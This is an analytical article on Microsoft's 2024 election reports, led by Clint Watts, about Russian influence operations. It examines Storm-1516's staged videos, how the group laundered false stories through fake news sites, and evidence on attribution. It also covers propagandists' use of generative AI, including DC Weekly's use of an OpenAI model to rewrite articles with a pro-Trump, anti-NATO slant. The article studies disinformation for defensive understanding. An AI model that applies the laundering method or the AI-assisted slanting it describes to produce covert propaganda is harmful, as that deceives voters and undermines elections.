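# Clint Watts's Microsoft reports on Russian influence and AI in the 2024 US election

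## Clint Watts, the election reports and the April 2024 findings on Ukraine

Between November 2023 and October 2024, Microsoft published five reports on foreign attempts to sway the 2024 US presidential election. All five cover Russia, which is the main subject of the April and September 2024 reports. The Microsoft Threat Analysis Center (MTAC), which tracks influence operations, produced all five. Influence operations are organised, often covert efforts by a state or its proxies to sway opinion or politics in another country. Clint Watts, who headed the team, presented most of its election findings to the public.

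Watts served as a US Army infantry officer, an FBI special agent and executive officer of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. He later founded Miburo, a digital analysis firm that Microsoft bought in July 2022, according to the Milken Institute's biography, *Clint Watts*. The biography lists him as head of Microsoft's Digital Threat Analysis Center, the earlier name of the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center (MTAC). The Council of Europe's undated profile, *Clint Watts*, lists him as General Manager of MTAC and a national security contributor to NBC News and MSNBC. Microsoft's page of his blog posts, also called *Clint Watts*, gives the same job title, but its newest post is from 23 October 2024. Neither page shows whether he still runs the center in late 2026.

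Microsoft described the team's methods in *5 things you need to know about tracking today's nation-state threats* (2025). MTAC uses "actor" to mean a set of activities, rather than a person. These activities share techniques and infrastructure (accounts, websites, blogs) and push a consistent message at a particular audience. Analysts mostly recognise actors by their habits, and during the 2024 election they could sometimes be quite sure within minutes who was behind a piece of content. That is plausible for groups that repeat themselves as much as these do, but outsiders can check little of it because MTAC published screenshots and some links with its judgements, but not the underlying data.

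The reports were part of a corporate programme. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Teresa Hutson, a vice president, promised them in *Microsoft announces new steps to help protect elections* (2023), the blog post that accompanied the first report. They also offered political campaigns a tool for digitally signing their media and endorsed a Senate bill against deceptive AI in political advertising. Watts signed the posts for the other four reports. The April post is missing from his author page but carries his name in a separate Microsoft listing. In the August post, *Iran targeting 2024 US election* (2024), he wrote that Microsoft would not endorse any candidate or party.

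| Blog post | Main subject of the report | Signed by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 November 2023 | Outlook for 2024, with lessons from earlier elections | Smith and Hutson |
| 17 April 2024 | Russian messaging against US support for Ukraine; first assessment of AI | Watts |
| 8 August 2024 | Iranian operations, with an update on Russia | Watts |
| 17 September 2024 | Russia's turn against Kamala Harris and Tim Walz | Watts |
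| 23 October 2024 | Foreign activity in the last weeks before the vote | Watts |

The first and third reports have cover dates one day later than their posts.

### Influence, interference and kinds of fake

In its first report, *Protecting Election 2024 from foreign malign influence* (2023), MTAC used definitions of election influence and interference from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Election influence covers any open or covert effort by a foreign government, or by people acting for it, to affect an election, its candidates or its voters' preferences. Interference is the subset of influence that targets the technical side of an election, such as voter registration. By these definitions, the Russian activity MTAC described in April 2024 was influence but not interference, though Watts titled his April post *Russian US election interference targets support for Ukraine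 after slow start*.

The terms "deepfake" and "AI-enhanced content" overlap. A deepfake is video, audio or imagery made or altered with AI to show a person saying or doing something they did not. AI-enhanced content is mostly authentic material with an AI-made part added, such as a cloned voice over real footage. In its October report, *Lead-up to Election Day 2024* (2024), MTAC used both terms for a single video of Harris with an AI-generated voice.

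In a staged video, which needs no AI, a hired person or an impostor acts out a false story for the camera. In September 2024, for example, someone posing as a park ranger accused Harris of killing a rhinoceros in Zambia. "Cheapfake" is a broader term for deceptions that use simple means, such as impersonation, misleading editing, or a real news outlet's logo pasted onto an invented story. In April 2024, MTAC called these "shallow".

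### A slow start, then 45 days of activity

MTAC wrote in its April report, *Nation-states engage in US-focused influence operations ahead of US presidential election* (2024), that foreign influence on the election had begun at a slower pace than in 2016 and 2020, but that the usual Russian actors had "kicked into gear" over the previous 45 days, or since about the start of March. MTAC gave no counts for any of the three elections, so the comparison rests on its analysts' experience of the earlier ones.

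Watts attributed the slow start to a less contested primary season. This fits what MTAC had reported in November. In 2015 and 2019 it had watched accounts take up positions across the political spectrum, apparently to influence whom each party nominated, but it saw little of this in 2023. The death of Yevgeny Prigozhin in August 2023 may also have contributed. He owned the Internet Research Agency, the "troll farm" notorious since 2016. MTAC found some of his people's accounts and outlets still active that autumn, and wrote that their staying power was still "to be determined".

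Messaging about Ukraine had grown over a slightly longer period, about two months. Microsoft traced it to at least 70 Russia-affiliated "activity sets", open and covert, in traditional and social media. In Microsoft's accompanying post, Watts called these "at least 70 Russian actors". But the team defines an actor as a collection of activities, so the 70 sets could belong to far fewer actors. In the August report, *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations* (2024), MTAC counted three Russian influence actors with campaigns aimed at the election.

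The figure of 70 is best taken as a sign of how widely Russian outlets and accounts had taken up the subject. It is also little guide to their effect, since Microsoft later estimated that about 5% of actors produce 95% of the impact. Microsoft judges impact by how many people see the content, how sensitive the topic and moment are, and how long the content keeps circulating.

The messages consistently portrayed President Volodymyr Zelensky as unethical and incompetent, Ukraine as a puppet or a failed state, and American aid as money for a corrupt and conspiratorial regime. Most of those that reached the US were in English, though some actors also used Spanish. MTAC's leading example was Storm-1516, a group that spreads the stories of supposed whistleblowers through fake news sites.

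### The Presidential Administration

The April report's main claim was that by 2024 the most prolific Russian influence actors were "backed by or affiliated with" the Russian Presidential Administration, the office that serves Vladimir Putin directly. In 2016 Russia had relied mainly on its intelligence services and the Internet Research Agency. MTAC took this change as a sign that Russian influence campaigns were becoming more centralised.

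MTAC gave no evidence for the claim at the time, and its wording was broad. "Affiliated" could describe a contractor as easily as a government department, and many of the state actors MTAC tracks are private companies. In The Record's *Russian disinformation efforts around US elections 'kicked into gear'* (2024), Jonathan Greig wrote of a single most prolific actor "housed within" the administration, a much more specific claim than MTAC had made.

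Better evidence about one group, Storm-1099, arrived in September. Most people know the group by the name of its Doppelganger campaign. Microsoft gives numbered "Storm" labels to groups it is still investigating, and by August it had renamed this one Ruza Flood. In early September the US Justice Department published material on the group's backing by Russia's Presidential Administration and on the role of ANO Dialog, a Russian state organisation. In its September report, *Russia leverages cyber proxies and Volga Flood assets in expansive influence efforts* (2024), MTAC wrote that this material confirmed links it had already observed. It added that Dialog employees had set up two of the group's covert outlets within two weeks of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and that teams of foreigners and young, multilingual Russians later ran them, "almost certainly" under Dialog's direction.

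The April claim holds up well for Ruza Flood, with both government and corporate sources supporting it. MTAC also judged that Rybar, a military blogging enterprise that it calls Volga Flood, got some of its resources from the administration. In the election reports, MTAC never spelled out a comparable tie for Storm-1516, the other group it singled out in April. The intelligence services were also still involved. The US government identified the leader of RaHDit, a hacking group that spread Kremlin propaganda, as an officer of the Federal Security Service (FSB). The change MTAC described is better understood as a shift in the relative importance of Russian institutions than as the replacement of one by another.

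### Forged outlets, Derkach and Star Blizzard

Storm-1099 ran forgeries of real media outlets as well as sites with their own brands, including "Election Watch" and "50 States of Lie", which covered US politics. The April report includes screenshots of articles from these sites. One warned that bribed courts could cause rebellions and split the country in two if the Supreme Court did not side with Donald Trump over his removal from the ballot in Colorado and Maine. Another claimed that American elections had long ago stopped being democratic.

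In August Microsoft wrote that Ruza Flood was still amplifying pro-Kremlin narratives but had spread no significant US election content since April. By September it was among the groups that had begun targeting Harris. The US government seized a number of its web domains that month, but within days the operators had moved outlets to new addresses, so the seizures apparently did little more than make extra work for them.

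Andrei Derkach, a former member of Ukraine's parliament whom the US has sanctioned as a Russian agent, works openly under his own name. In the 2020 campaign he led "NABU Leaks", a series of allegations against Joe Biden under the name of Ukraine's anti-corruption bureau. He reappeared on social media in early January 2024, for the first time since the 2022 invasion, in an interview recorded in Belarus, where he repeated old claims about Biden and other US political figures and added new ones. Microsoft inferred that the campaign, though it focused on one candidate, was ultimately meant to reduce American support for Ukraine. Biden was both the presumptive Democratic nominee and the president sending the aid, so attacking him served either purpose, and the interview alone is not enough to establish which was the main one.

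The third strand was hacking. Star Blizzard, a group with ties to the FSB, had stepped up its activity in the preceding months, mainly against Western think tanks. The British government has accused it of political interference. MTAC worried about a repeat of the hack-and-leak method, in which intruders steal private files and publish them at a damaging moment. It wrote that the activity had no apparent direct connection to the election "yet" and that it "may be" the first of a series of hacking campaigns. The Record dropped the "may be" and reported that Russian groups were already using hack-and-leak operations. MTAC's warning was reasonable, but none of its three later election reports returned to Star Blizzard or described a Russian leak of files stolen from a 2024 presidential campaign.

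### Was it about Ukraine?

Watts saw the Russian effort as a campaign about policy. In his April post, he wrote that it focused on undermining US support for Ukraine, whereas China was exploiting social divisions and Iran had so far done little. After the August report, he again contrasted Russia with Iran, telling NPR that the Russians were "very focused on shaping the outcome of the election". GZERO Media quoted the remark in *How Iran is messing with the US election*. On this view, the outcome mattered to Moscow because the next president would decide how much help Kyiv got.

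The April timing fits this reading. Congress was still debating a new aid package for Ukraine, and the House of Representatives passed it on 20 April, three days after the report came out. But the timing also complicates the link to the election, because messages against aid in March and April could have been aimed at that vote. MTAC had no obvious way to separate attempts to influence the vote from attempts to influence the election.

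Some of the material fits the focus on Ukraine less well. MTAC listed three Russian aims: to influence US policy on the war, weaken support for NATO, and entangle the US in domestic infighting that would distract it from the world stage. The articles about bribed courts and coming rebellions fall under the third aim, as do the "TEXASvsUSA" accounts that Rybar created in January and February 2024, which used the dispute over immigration to call for mobilisation and violence. MTAC did not report on these accounts until August.

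Microsoft offered a way to reconcile all this in September, writing that Ruza Flood hoped social rifts would produce anti-Ukraine sentiment. That may be right, but then almost any divisive post counts as evidence of a Ukraine motive, and it is hard to say what would count as evidence against one.

MTAC wrote that in three consecutive presidential elections, all the Russian influence actors had turned on the Democratic candidate in the final 90 days. People who want only chaos have no strong reason to prefer one party, so this supports Watts's view that the Russians cared who won. It doesn't show that Ukraine was the whole explanation, since the first of those elections, in 2016, came more than five years before the full-scale invasion.

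Russian disinformation was still targeting both Democrats and supporters of Ukraine in October 2026. Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, both Democrats with senior intelligence roles, described these efforts ahead of the midterms, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms*. In *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms*, Bond (2026) cited researchers who said Kremlin-backed groups were returning to the tactics of earlier elections.

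Storm-1516 turned from Ukraine to the US election in late April 2024, within about two weeks of MTAC's report describing the emphasis on Ukraine. Two of the three invented scandals that Microsoft listed from the following months still involved Ukrainians. One was about a Kyiv troll farm working for the CIA, and the other was about Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Trump.

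## Staged videos and how Storm-1516 spread them

Storm-1516's stories reached Americans by a route that Microsoft called laundering. As with money, the operators pass a false story through channels that look independent until its origin is hard to see. MTAC described four steps:

1. A supposed whistleblower or citizen journalist tells the story in a video on a newly created channel.
2. A network of websites, which the operators secretly manage, covers the video as news.
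3. Russian expatriates, officials and sympathisers amplify the coverage.
4. Americans repost the story, probably without knowing where it came from.

The websites let everyone further down the line cite what looks like a news report instead of an anonymous video.

Researchers at Clemson University identified Storm-1516 in December 2023, before Microsoft named it, according to Facta's *Storm-1516, the pro-Russian disinformation operation threatening the public debate* (2025). The fullest public account is a study of 77 of the group's operations by VIGINUM, the French state agency that monitors foreign digital interference. Its parent body, the SGDSN, published the study in May 2025.

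### The hit-and-run story

On 20 August 2024, someone registered the web address kbsf-tv.com. At about 6 a.m. on 2 September, a site at that address, under the name "KBSF San Francisco News", posted a story accusing Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run. Czopek and Tuquero (2024) reconstructed what happened next in *No proof Kamala Harris injured a person in 2011 car crash*, written for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

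The story came with a nearly five-minute video in which a woman in a wheelchair, "Alicia Brown", said that a car had hit her at the corner of Post and Jones Streets on 7 June 2011, when she was 13. She said she was walking home from the cinema with her mother, and the car was going the wrong way down a one-way street. By her account, the driver looked back and left. Two men then came to the hospital and told her mother that the driver was Harris, then California's attorney general, and that the family would be in trouble if the story got out. That would explain why no record of the crash existed. She said she had decided to speak because her mother had since died.

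Almost none of the story's details checked out. The federal register of television stations does not list KBSF, and San Francisco police found no report of such a crash. A photograph of a smashed windscreen came from a 2018 accident in Guam, and the X-rays came from medical journals. The article and the video spelled the woman's name differently. Swenson (2024) reported for the Associated Press, in *Microsoft traces fake Kamala Harris hit-and-run video back to Russian troll farm*, that social media users immediately pointed out some of these flaws. Several news organisations and fact-checkers also debunked the story.

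The earliest post about the story that PolitiFact found on X was by Liz Churchill, who describes herself as a conspiracy theorist, on 3 September. Minutes later "miguelifornia", part of a pro-Trump network of meme accounts, shared the link and then the video. An account called "I Meme Therefore I Am" followed within two hours and drew 11,000 reposts. The site that published the story went offline two days after publishing it, according to CBS News' *Sham U.S. news site spreads false claims about Kamala Harris*, but by then people were sharing screenshots and copies of the video.

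Expert analysis and detection software gave different answers about how the operators made the video. Tereszcuk (2024), in *Fact Check*, ran it through a University at Buffalo detection tool. Four of the tool's seven video detectors and four of its five audio detectors rated the video as probably AI-made. But Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the university, could not confirm any use of generative AI. He heard sighs and slurred sounds that AI models had difficulty producing, and did not see the inconsistent teeth that often reveal a generated face. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at Berkeley, tested the voice and face and concluded that the video was a staged interview, a "cheap fake". The experts' judgement is more convincing than the scores because the detectors gave conflicting results and Lyu could point to specific features.

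The case fits MTAC's four steps only loosely. The video apparently had no channel of its own and was published directly on the fake news site, so one website covered the first two steps. VIGINUM counted at least 18 operations that began on sites or accounts of this kind, mostly after May 2024. The third step is less clear. CBS News found pro-Russian Telegram channels sharing the video, but neither CBS nor PolitiFact traced it from those channels to Churchill. None of the three X accounts is on VIGINUM's list of channels that the operators had probably paid or activated, though the list includes only channels that VIGINUM saw in several operations.

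### Who was behind it

In September, Microsoft attributed the video to Storm-1516, citing the group's familiar method but publishing no technical evidence. McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, told CBS News that the site resembled a network of more than 160 sham news sites connected to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff living in Russia. Asked whether he had helped create the site, Dougan answered, "I can't help what they imply." VIGINUM later attributed kbsf-tv.com with high confidence to the same network, known as CopyCop. It grouped the network's sites by similarities in how their owners registered, configured and ran them.

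On 23 September the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which spoke for the US intelligence agencies on election threats, also blamed Russia for the hit-and-run video. One sentence in its *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024) said that Russian influence actors had staged it and had altered videos of Harris's speeches. The update named no group and showed no evidence. In October Microsoft wrote that this confirmed its finding about Storm-1516, but the ODNI had confirmed only that the video was staged and that Russians were responsible. The attribution to Storm-1516 rests on Microsoft's judgement and VIGINUM's later work.

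### A rally, a rhinoceros and a billboard

According to VIGINUM, Storm-1516's first video of the new campaign appeared on X on 30 August. It seemed to show two Black men beating a bloodied white woman, and the accounts spreading it said that she had attended a Trump rally and that her attackers supported Harris. Microsoft judged that the group wanted to stir up racial and political tension. Swenson quoted one commenter who called the video "the kind of stuff to start civil wars". The video has no whistleblower, and Microsoft described no fake news site behind it.

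The rhinoceros story follows the laundering sequence much more closely. Microsoft dates it to 25 September and VIGINUM to 24 September. In a staged interview, a man posing as a park ranger said Harris had killed an endangered rhinoceros in Zambia. The video appeared on a YouTube channel that still had no other content a month later. A website used in earlier Storm-1516 operations repeated the story and linked to the video. A correspondent for RT, the Russian state broadcaster, then promoted it on social media, linking to that website.

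Microsoft called the video "clearly scripted and unconvincing" but thought this mattered little because the group's strength was building a superficial trail of evidence. Someone who looked up the ranger's story would find both a video and an article about it. Microsoft did not name the RT correspondent, but the pattern is common. VIGINUM found that Chay Bowes, an Irish-born journalist who has worked for RT and lives in Russia, relayed almost all the group's stories within hours.

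Storm-1679, the other group making fake videos about Harris, usually imitates well-known institutions to make its videos credible. Its autumn videos imitated Fox News, the FBI and the technology magazine Wired. In early September it posted a video of a fake billboard in Times Square with what Stars and Stripes described as vulgar messages claiming that Harris wanted to change children's gender. The setting made the billboard look real without a witness or an invented news outlet. The group first published the video on Telegram, and it was on X within hours. Storm-1679 had routinely used Russian-language Telegram channels, but that month it moved its distribution to X, where its videos got more engagement.

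The two groups' methods overlap. Storm-1516 also forged an article from the British newspaper The Independent and, before the 2024 French elections, a campaign website for Emmanuel Macron's coalition. The fake site offered voters €100.

### The turn to Harris

Microsoft's boldest claim in September was that direction "from the top of the Kremlin" had led Storm-1516, Storm-1679 and Ruza Flood to make a "synchronized shift" to attacking Harris's campaign. It based this on Russian operations having turned against the Democrat late in three consecutive elections.

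The dates support a shift toward targeting Harris. Joe Biden withdrew on 21 July, and Microsoft's *Russian election interference efforts focus on the Harris-Walz campaign*, the post accompanying the report, described Russian groups as struggling at first to adjust. The first operation on VIGINUM's list aimed at Harris or her supporters is the rally video of 30 August. Of the next 12 operations it lists, through election day, 10 concerned the American election. Storm-1679 changed targets at the beginning of September. For Ruza Flood, however, Microsoft gave neither a date nor an example of an attack on Harris, and it published no data for the two earlier elections.

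The two groups could have changed target within days of each other for simpler reasons. Once the Democratic candidate changed, any group attacking the candidate had to find new material in the same few weeks. Microsoft described the shift as an attempt to exploit any perceived weaknesses in the new candidates. Storm-1679 had also spent months on France and the Paris Olympics, which ended on 11 August.

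Contractors who knew what Moscow wanted could have picked the target themselves, without a new order. US agencies still judged that Russia favoured Trump, according to the ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Early October 2024* (2024). When Vladimir Putin said publicly that he supported Harris, an official dismissed this as no guide to Russia's covert intentions, according to Good Morning America's *Foreign actors 'ramping up' influence campaigns as the election draws closer*. Clint Watts gave Swenson a slightly different motive, saying that the groups did not necessarily back particular candidates but wanted to undermine anyone "supporting Ukraine in their policy". Harris had promised to continue American support, so this motive could also have led contractors to target her.

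The best argument for Microsoft's view that direction came from the top is that the groups seem to have answered to different parts of the state. The Justice Department's material tied Ruza Flood to the Presidential Administration, while later allegations tied Storm-1516 to military intelligence. Anyone coordinating the two groups would probably have needed authority over both institutions. But this supports Microsoft's view only if the groups' turn required coordination. Internal instructions, or identical wording from unconnected groups on the same day, would have been much stronger evidence, and Microsoft published neither. The Kremlin denied any attempt to influence the election. Direction from the top is plausible, but Microsoft stated it with more confidence than its published evidence allows.

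### What VIGINUM found

The French study covers August 2023 to 5 March 2025. Of the 77 operations, 35 aimed to damage Ukraine's image. The other 42 targeted Western governments, politicians and elections or the exiled Russian opposition, and at least 12 of them concerned the American election. VIGINUM concluded, much as Watts had argued, that the main goal was still to discredit Ukraine, probably in the hope of getting Western aid suspended.

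VIGINUM estimated that in more than half of the operations, the group had recruited people to record a voice-over, play a whistleblower or act in a scene. Most just read out a text, and many of those speaking English or French had strong Eastern European accents. In one early video, a woman said she worked at Cartier in New York and had served Ukraine's first lady. Fact-checkers identified her as a student who had lived in St Petersburg.

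VIGINUM found that in at least half of the operations, though not in the hit-and-run case, Storm-1516 also laundered its stories by placing articles in established foreign media, mostly in Africa and the Middle East. In July 2024, for example, a false story that Germany's foreign minister had bought sexual services in Nigeria appeared on a throwaway YouTube account. A Nigerian news site carried it the next day, and pro-Russian accounts were repeating it from that site a day later. VIGINUM is highly confident that the group pays for such articles. At least seven carried labels such as "sponsored", and The South African, a news site, admitted taking about €620 for one.

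The study's conclusions about who runs the operation are less certain. The evidence is strongest against Dougan. VIGINUM holds him responsible for setting up and maintaining the CopyCop sites and thinks he may also help write the stories. The Associated Press treated CopyCop and Storm-1516 as two names for one group, but VIGINUM considers CopyCop a network of websites that Storm-1516 almost always uses and that other Russian operations also use.

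Storm-1516 also has strong links to what remained of Yevgeny Prigozhin's organisation. Influencers connected to a foundation he created amplified nearly every story, and Storm-1516 twice promoted websites that the old Internet Research Agency had set up. Microsoft judged in 2024 that veterans of the agency might be running Storm-1516 from St Petersburg. VIGINUM could not confirm all of this, but it found that the two operations must have coordinated on the two occasions when Storm-1516 promoted the websites.

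The evidence of a link to the Russian state is weaker. The suspected link is the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank founded by the nationalist philosopher Aleksandr Dugin and led by Valery Korovin. The US Treasury later sanctioned both the think tank and Korovin. According to documents that The Washington Post obtained from a European intelligence service, Yury Khoroshenky financed and coordinated the work. He is allegedly an officer in Unit 29155 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. VIGINUM found a conference programme that listed a man with a very similar name as the think tank's deputy director. In leaked data, it also found a Yury Khoroshenky registered at the address of GRU headquarters. But it could not confirm that he or his unit took a direct part.

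The French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025) was similarly careful about who directed the operation. It referred to people "particularly close to the Russian Government" and to suggested links to its propaganda machine. Much of VIGINUM's account of the organisers also draws on journalists, American agencies and Microsoft, so it is only partly an independent check.

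### Destroyed ballots and illegal voters

In its last report before the vote, on 23 October, Microsoft warned that Russia, Iran and China might try to cast doubt on the result by amplifying claims of fraud. The next day, a video fabricated by Storm-1516 appeared that seemed to show someone tearing up ballots for Trump in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. Local officials quickly debunked it. On 25 October the ODNI (2024), the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA announced that Russian actors had made it. This public attribution took a day, compared with three weeks for US agencies to attribute the hit-and-run video.

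A second video, from 31 October, showed two men who claimed to be Haitian immigrants voting illegally for Harris in several Georgia counties. Georgia's secretary of state refuted it, and on 1 November the ODNI (2024) and its partners attributed it to Russian influence actors, along with a video accusing someone associated with the Democratic ticket of taking a bribe from an entertainer. In a further statement before polls closed, the ODNI attributed two more items to Russian influence actors: a fake interview about fraud in Arizona and an article alleging that officials across the swing states were planning to rig the vote.

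As in September, the agencies named no group. They based the first two judgements on information available to them and on the past behaviour of other Russian actors. VIGINUM lists the ballot video and the Georgia video as Storm-1516's work, as does the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian influence network produces videos falsely depicting 2024 election fraud*.

Contrary to the usual order, an American was the first to post the Georgia video. He was a conservative influencer in Massachusetts who later admitted to CNN that Simeon Boikov, a pro-Russian activist living in the Russian consulate in Sydney, had paid him $100 for the post. Boikov had paid him about ten times, at first for memes and later for political material. The Alliance for Securing Democracy describes the influencer as unwitting, so he fits MTAC's description of Americans who spread a story without knowing its source,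 except that he was paid.

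## How far AI figured in the campaigns

The hit-and-run and rhinoceros stories required little more than people willing to act on camera. This fits Microsoft's prediction from April 2024, when most discussion of the year's elections was about deepfakes.

### The April argument

MTAC worked with three other Microsoft teams to log and assess states' use of generative AI in influence operations. Russia, China and Iran had all used it since the previous summer. In its April report, Microsoft wrote that this content had rarely reached many people on social media and deceived audiences in only a few cases. Fake news stories with a real outlet's logo, a simple forgery typical of Russian operations, got several times as many views and shares as any fully synthetic video MTAC had assessed. MTAC therefore expected the simplest manipulations to have the most impact in November.

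Outsiders cannot check this comparison, because MTAC published neither the number of incidents it logged nor their view counts. In September Watts told the Billington Cybersecurity Summit that the team had logged "hundreds of instances" over 14 months, according to Breaking Defense's *Deepfakes deepfail*. That figure covers every state and any use of AI. MTAC could log only the fakes it recognised as AI-made, so it was most likely to miss the convincing ones. But it probably missed few that reached millions of people, because fact-checkers look closely at such videos.

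The prediction is also vague, because the report contrasts the simplest manipulations with the most complex uses of AI, and a cloned voice over real footage falls somewhere in between. In the accompanying blog post, Microsoft counted AI audio and AI-enhanced content among the "shallow" fakes that would probably succeed. A successful fake with a cloned voice would therefore have confirmed the post's prediction, but it would have counted against reading the report to mean that AI would matter little.

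### When AI content works better

MTAC listed five conditions under which AI content had more effect:

- Adding AI to real material works better than generating everything. A cloned voice over real footage is more convincing than a wholly synthetic video, and it is cheaper and simpler to make.
- Audio works better than video. Voice recordings to train on are easier to find, the work takes less computing power, and listeners have no visual flaws to notice. MTAC's example was fake audio of a politician and a journalist during an election in Slovakia.
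- Private settings work better than public ones.
- People are easier to deceive during a crisis or breaking news. Accounts linked to the Chinese Communist Party had posted AI-made images during the Maui wildfires of 2023.
- Impersonations of little-known people work better than impersonations of famous ones. American voters had seen hundreds or thousands of videos of the candidates, but might never have seen a local election worker.

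The report and the blog post explain the private setting differently. In the report, it is where people encounter the fake. Someone who receives it in a phone call or direct message has nobody else there to point out its flaws, whereas crowds on social media are good at spotting them. In the post, it is where the fake supposedly comes from, "such as a phone call". A fake recording of a private call posted on X would meet the post's condition but not the report's. The Washington Times (2024) quoted Watts as saying in September that "the setting matters, public versus private", which fits either explanation.

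Microsoft cautioned that if anyone launched a sophisticated deepfake to influence the November vote, the tool they used had "likely not yet entered the marketplace". This caveat was sensible because new tools were appearing quickly, but it limited the assessment to the tools of early 2024.

In September Watts said that all the Russian actors MTAC had seen had tried deepfakes and then gone back to "bread and butter, small video manipulations". But in its October report, subtitled *Russia, Iran, and China continue influence campaigns in final weeks* (2024), MTAC wrote that over the past month it had seen Russian actors integrating generative AI into their election efforts. Its main example was a fake of Kamala Harris.

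### The Harris deepfake

In mid-September, Russian-language accounts on X and Telegram posted a video in which Harris appeared to joke about the attempts to assassinate Donald Trump. An AI-generated version of her voice said Trump refused to "even die with dignity". MTAC judged that Russian influence actors had made the video to stir up anger at Harris, but did not name a group. On 23 September an RT correspondent posted it on X, where it got tens of thousands of views. MTAC's footnote links to the account of Chay Bowes, who also spread stories by Storm-1516.

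The staged hit-and-run video, by contrast, had received millions of impressions. Microsoft wrote that this illustrated how older, cruder techniques had "much more impact and reach" than AI content.

The staged hit-and-run video and the Harris deepfake differed in much more than the use of AI, so comparing them can't show how AI affected their reach. Pro-Trump meme accounts had spread the hit-and-run story to a large American audience, while the deepfake circulated first among Russian-language accounts and then through a correspondent for Russian state media. The staged video featured a supposed victim with a long, detailed story, while the deepfake contained a single crass remark. Microsoft also measured their reach differently, counting views on X for the deepfake and impressions across several platforms for the staged video.

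The deepfake used AI audio, and MTAC called it AI-enhanced. Under MTAC's own conditions, both should have made it more effective, but impersonating one of the best-known people in the country should have made it less so.

A third video gives the argument a little more support. Microsoft reported in September that Storm-1516's staged video of an attack on a supposed Trump supporter had also received millions of views. But the same group made both of the successful videos, so their success may owe as much to its network of influencers as to how it made them. A better test would be an AI-made video from Storm-1516, spread in the usual way, and the group's next big success may have been one.

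### The man who said he was Matthew Metro

On 16 October a four-minute video appeared on X in which a man calling himself Matthew Metro accused Tim Walz, Harris's running mate, of sexual assault. He said Walz had taught him at Mankato West High School in Minnesota and had groped and kissed him. The video got nearly 5 million views on X in less than 24 hours, and copies spread on other platforms.

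Walz did teach at the school, and a real Matthew Metro did go there. The Washington Post found Metro, who said he was not the man in the video, he had never met Walz and no assault had taken place. In *Deepfake or cheapfake?*, a fact check for the Australian news agency AAP, Williams (2024) noted that Metro and the man in the video have different facial features and that their voices sound completely different.

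MTAC attributed the video to Storm-1516 with moderate confidence, without explaining why. US intelligence agencies then said that Russians had created and amplified it. Their statement supports MTAC's view that the video was Russian, but doesn't by itself establish that Storm-1516 was responsible.

Experts disagreed about how the Russians had made the video. Andrew Lensen, who teaches AI at Victoria University in Wellington, thought it was probably a deepfake. He noticed that the man's upper and lower teeth often merged just before he closed his lips, and that his eyebrows rose at moments that didn't match his speech. The picture also jumped in or out between sentences. But Lensen said the low resolution made it hard to be sure, and that makers of deepfakes often use low resolution to hide flaws.

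Hany Farid, who had judged the hit-and-run video to be staged, thought this one was more likely a cheapfake too, with one man impersonating another. He used models trained to tell real voices, faces and mouth movements from AI-made ones. The models detected minor signs of AI in the audio, none in the face and no evidence of lips altered to match new speech.

Farid's conclusion is somewhat better supported, since he tested three features separately and ordinary editing could explain the jumps Lensen saw. But detection models can miss the output of newer tools, so his conclusion isn't decisive. MTAC wrote only that the video showed "signs of manipulation" and that researchers were still unsure of the type and extent.

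The US Treasury later described what may be the same video. On 31 December 2024, it sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, the Moscow think tank that may link Storm-1516 to the GRU. According to *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, the center "manipulated a video" to make baseless accusations about a 2024 vice-presidential candidate. The Treasury didn't name the candidate, but its description fits the Walz video. It mentioned the manipulation separately from the center's use of generative AI, so the statement doesn't show whether the center used AI to manipulate the video.

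If the man was an actor, the video's 5 million views are some of the best evidence that Russian groups didn't need AI. If he was AI-made, the video is a serious counterexample to the October report, in which MTAC declared the older methods superior but left this case open. It would still fit one of MTAC's five conditions from April, since hardly any viewers knew what Matthew Metro looked like.

### AI that viewers do not see

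At the Billington summit, Watts said that the "most overlooked and valuable" use of large language models was producing more content in a foreign language. Most of this content was text, with some AI voice-overs. He thought the models were bad at inventing stories, and had never seen one come up with a narrative that stuck.

MTAC wrote in September that Volga Flood, also known as Rybar, was among the leading Russian groups using AI to do more than their staff could alone. Volga Flood's staff already included regional analysts, illustrators, map-makers and foreign-language specialists. MTAC gave no examples or figures, so it is unclear how much of the group's election material came from AI.

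The evidence is much better for DC Weekly, a fake American news site that MTAC had named in April as one of the outlets carrying Storm-1516's stories. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected nearly everything the site had published and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Until 20 September 2023, the site's operators copied articles, largely from RT and the far-right American site The Gateway Pundit, and changed little more than the name of the source. From that date, the site's articles had new wording, but their facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles published elsewhere on the same day.

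The operators had started using an OpenAI model and were careless about it. One article from the first day carried a note that GPT-3 had generated it. Other notes showed instructions to favour Republicans and Trump or to take a cynical tone about NATO. The operators also had AI score articles from other outlets for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to rewrite.

After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. The comparison is fairly cautious because Wack and colleagues used the busier part of the earlier period and left out a two-month lull just before the switch. They could not rule out that the site's staffing, budget or something else had changed at the same time.

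They also measured the range of topics in each article by estimating the share *p* of each of 28 topics and calculating the entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*. This is zero when an article is entirely about one topic and rises as it mixes more topics more evenly. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which shows more mixing within articles but does not necessarily mean that the site covered more subjects. The change in sources is more direct evidence of broader coverage. AI let the operators translate Russian state media and add a slant to mainstream American reporting, so they no longer depended on a few sites that already shared their politics.

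To test whether quality had fallen, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the invasion of Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after it. Both sets made readers substantially more likely to agree with an article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site about equally credible in both periods. A test with 20 articles could miss a small loss of quality, but the operators had more than doubled their output with no obvious loss of persuasiveness.

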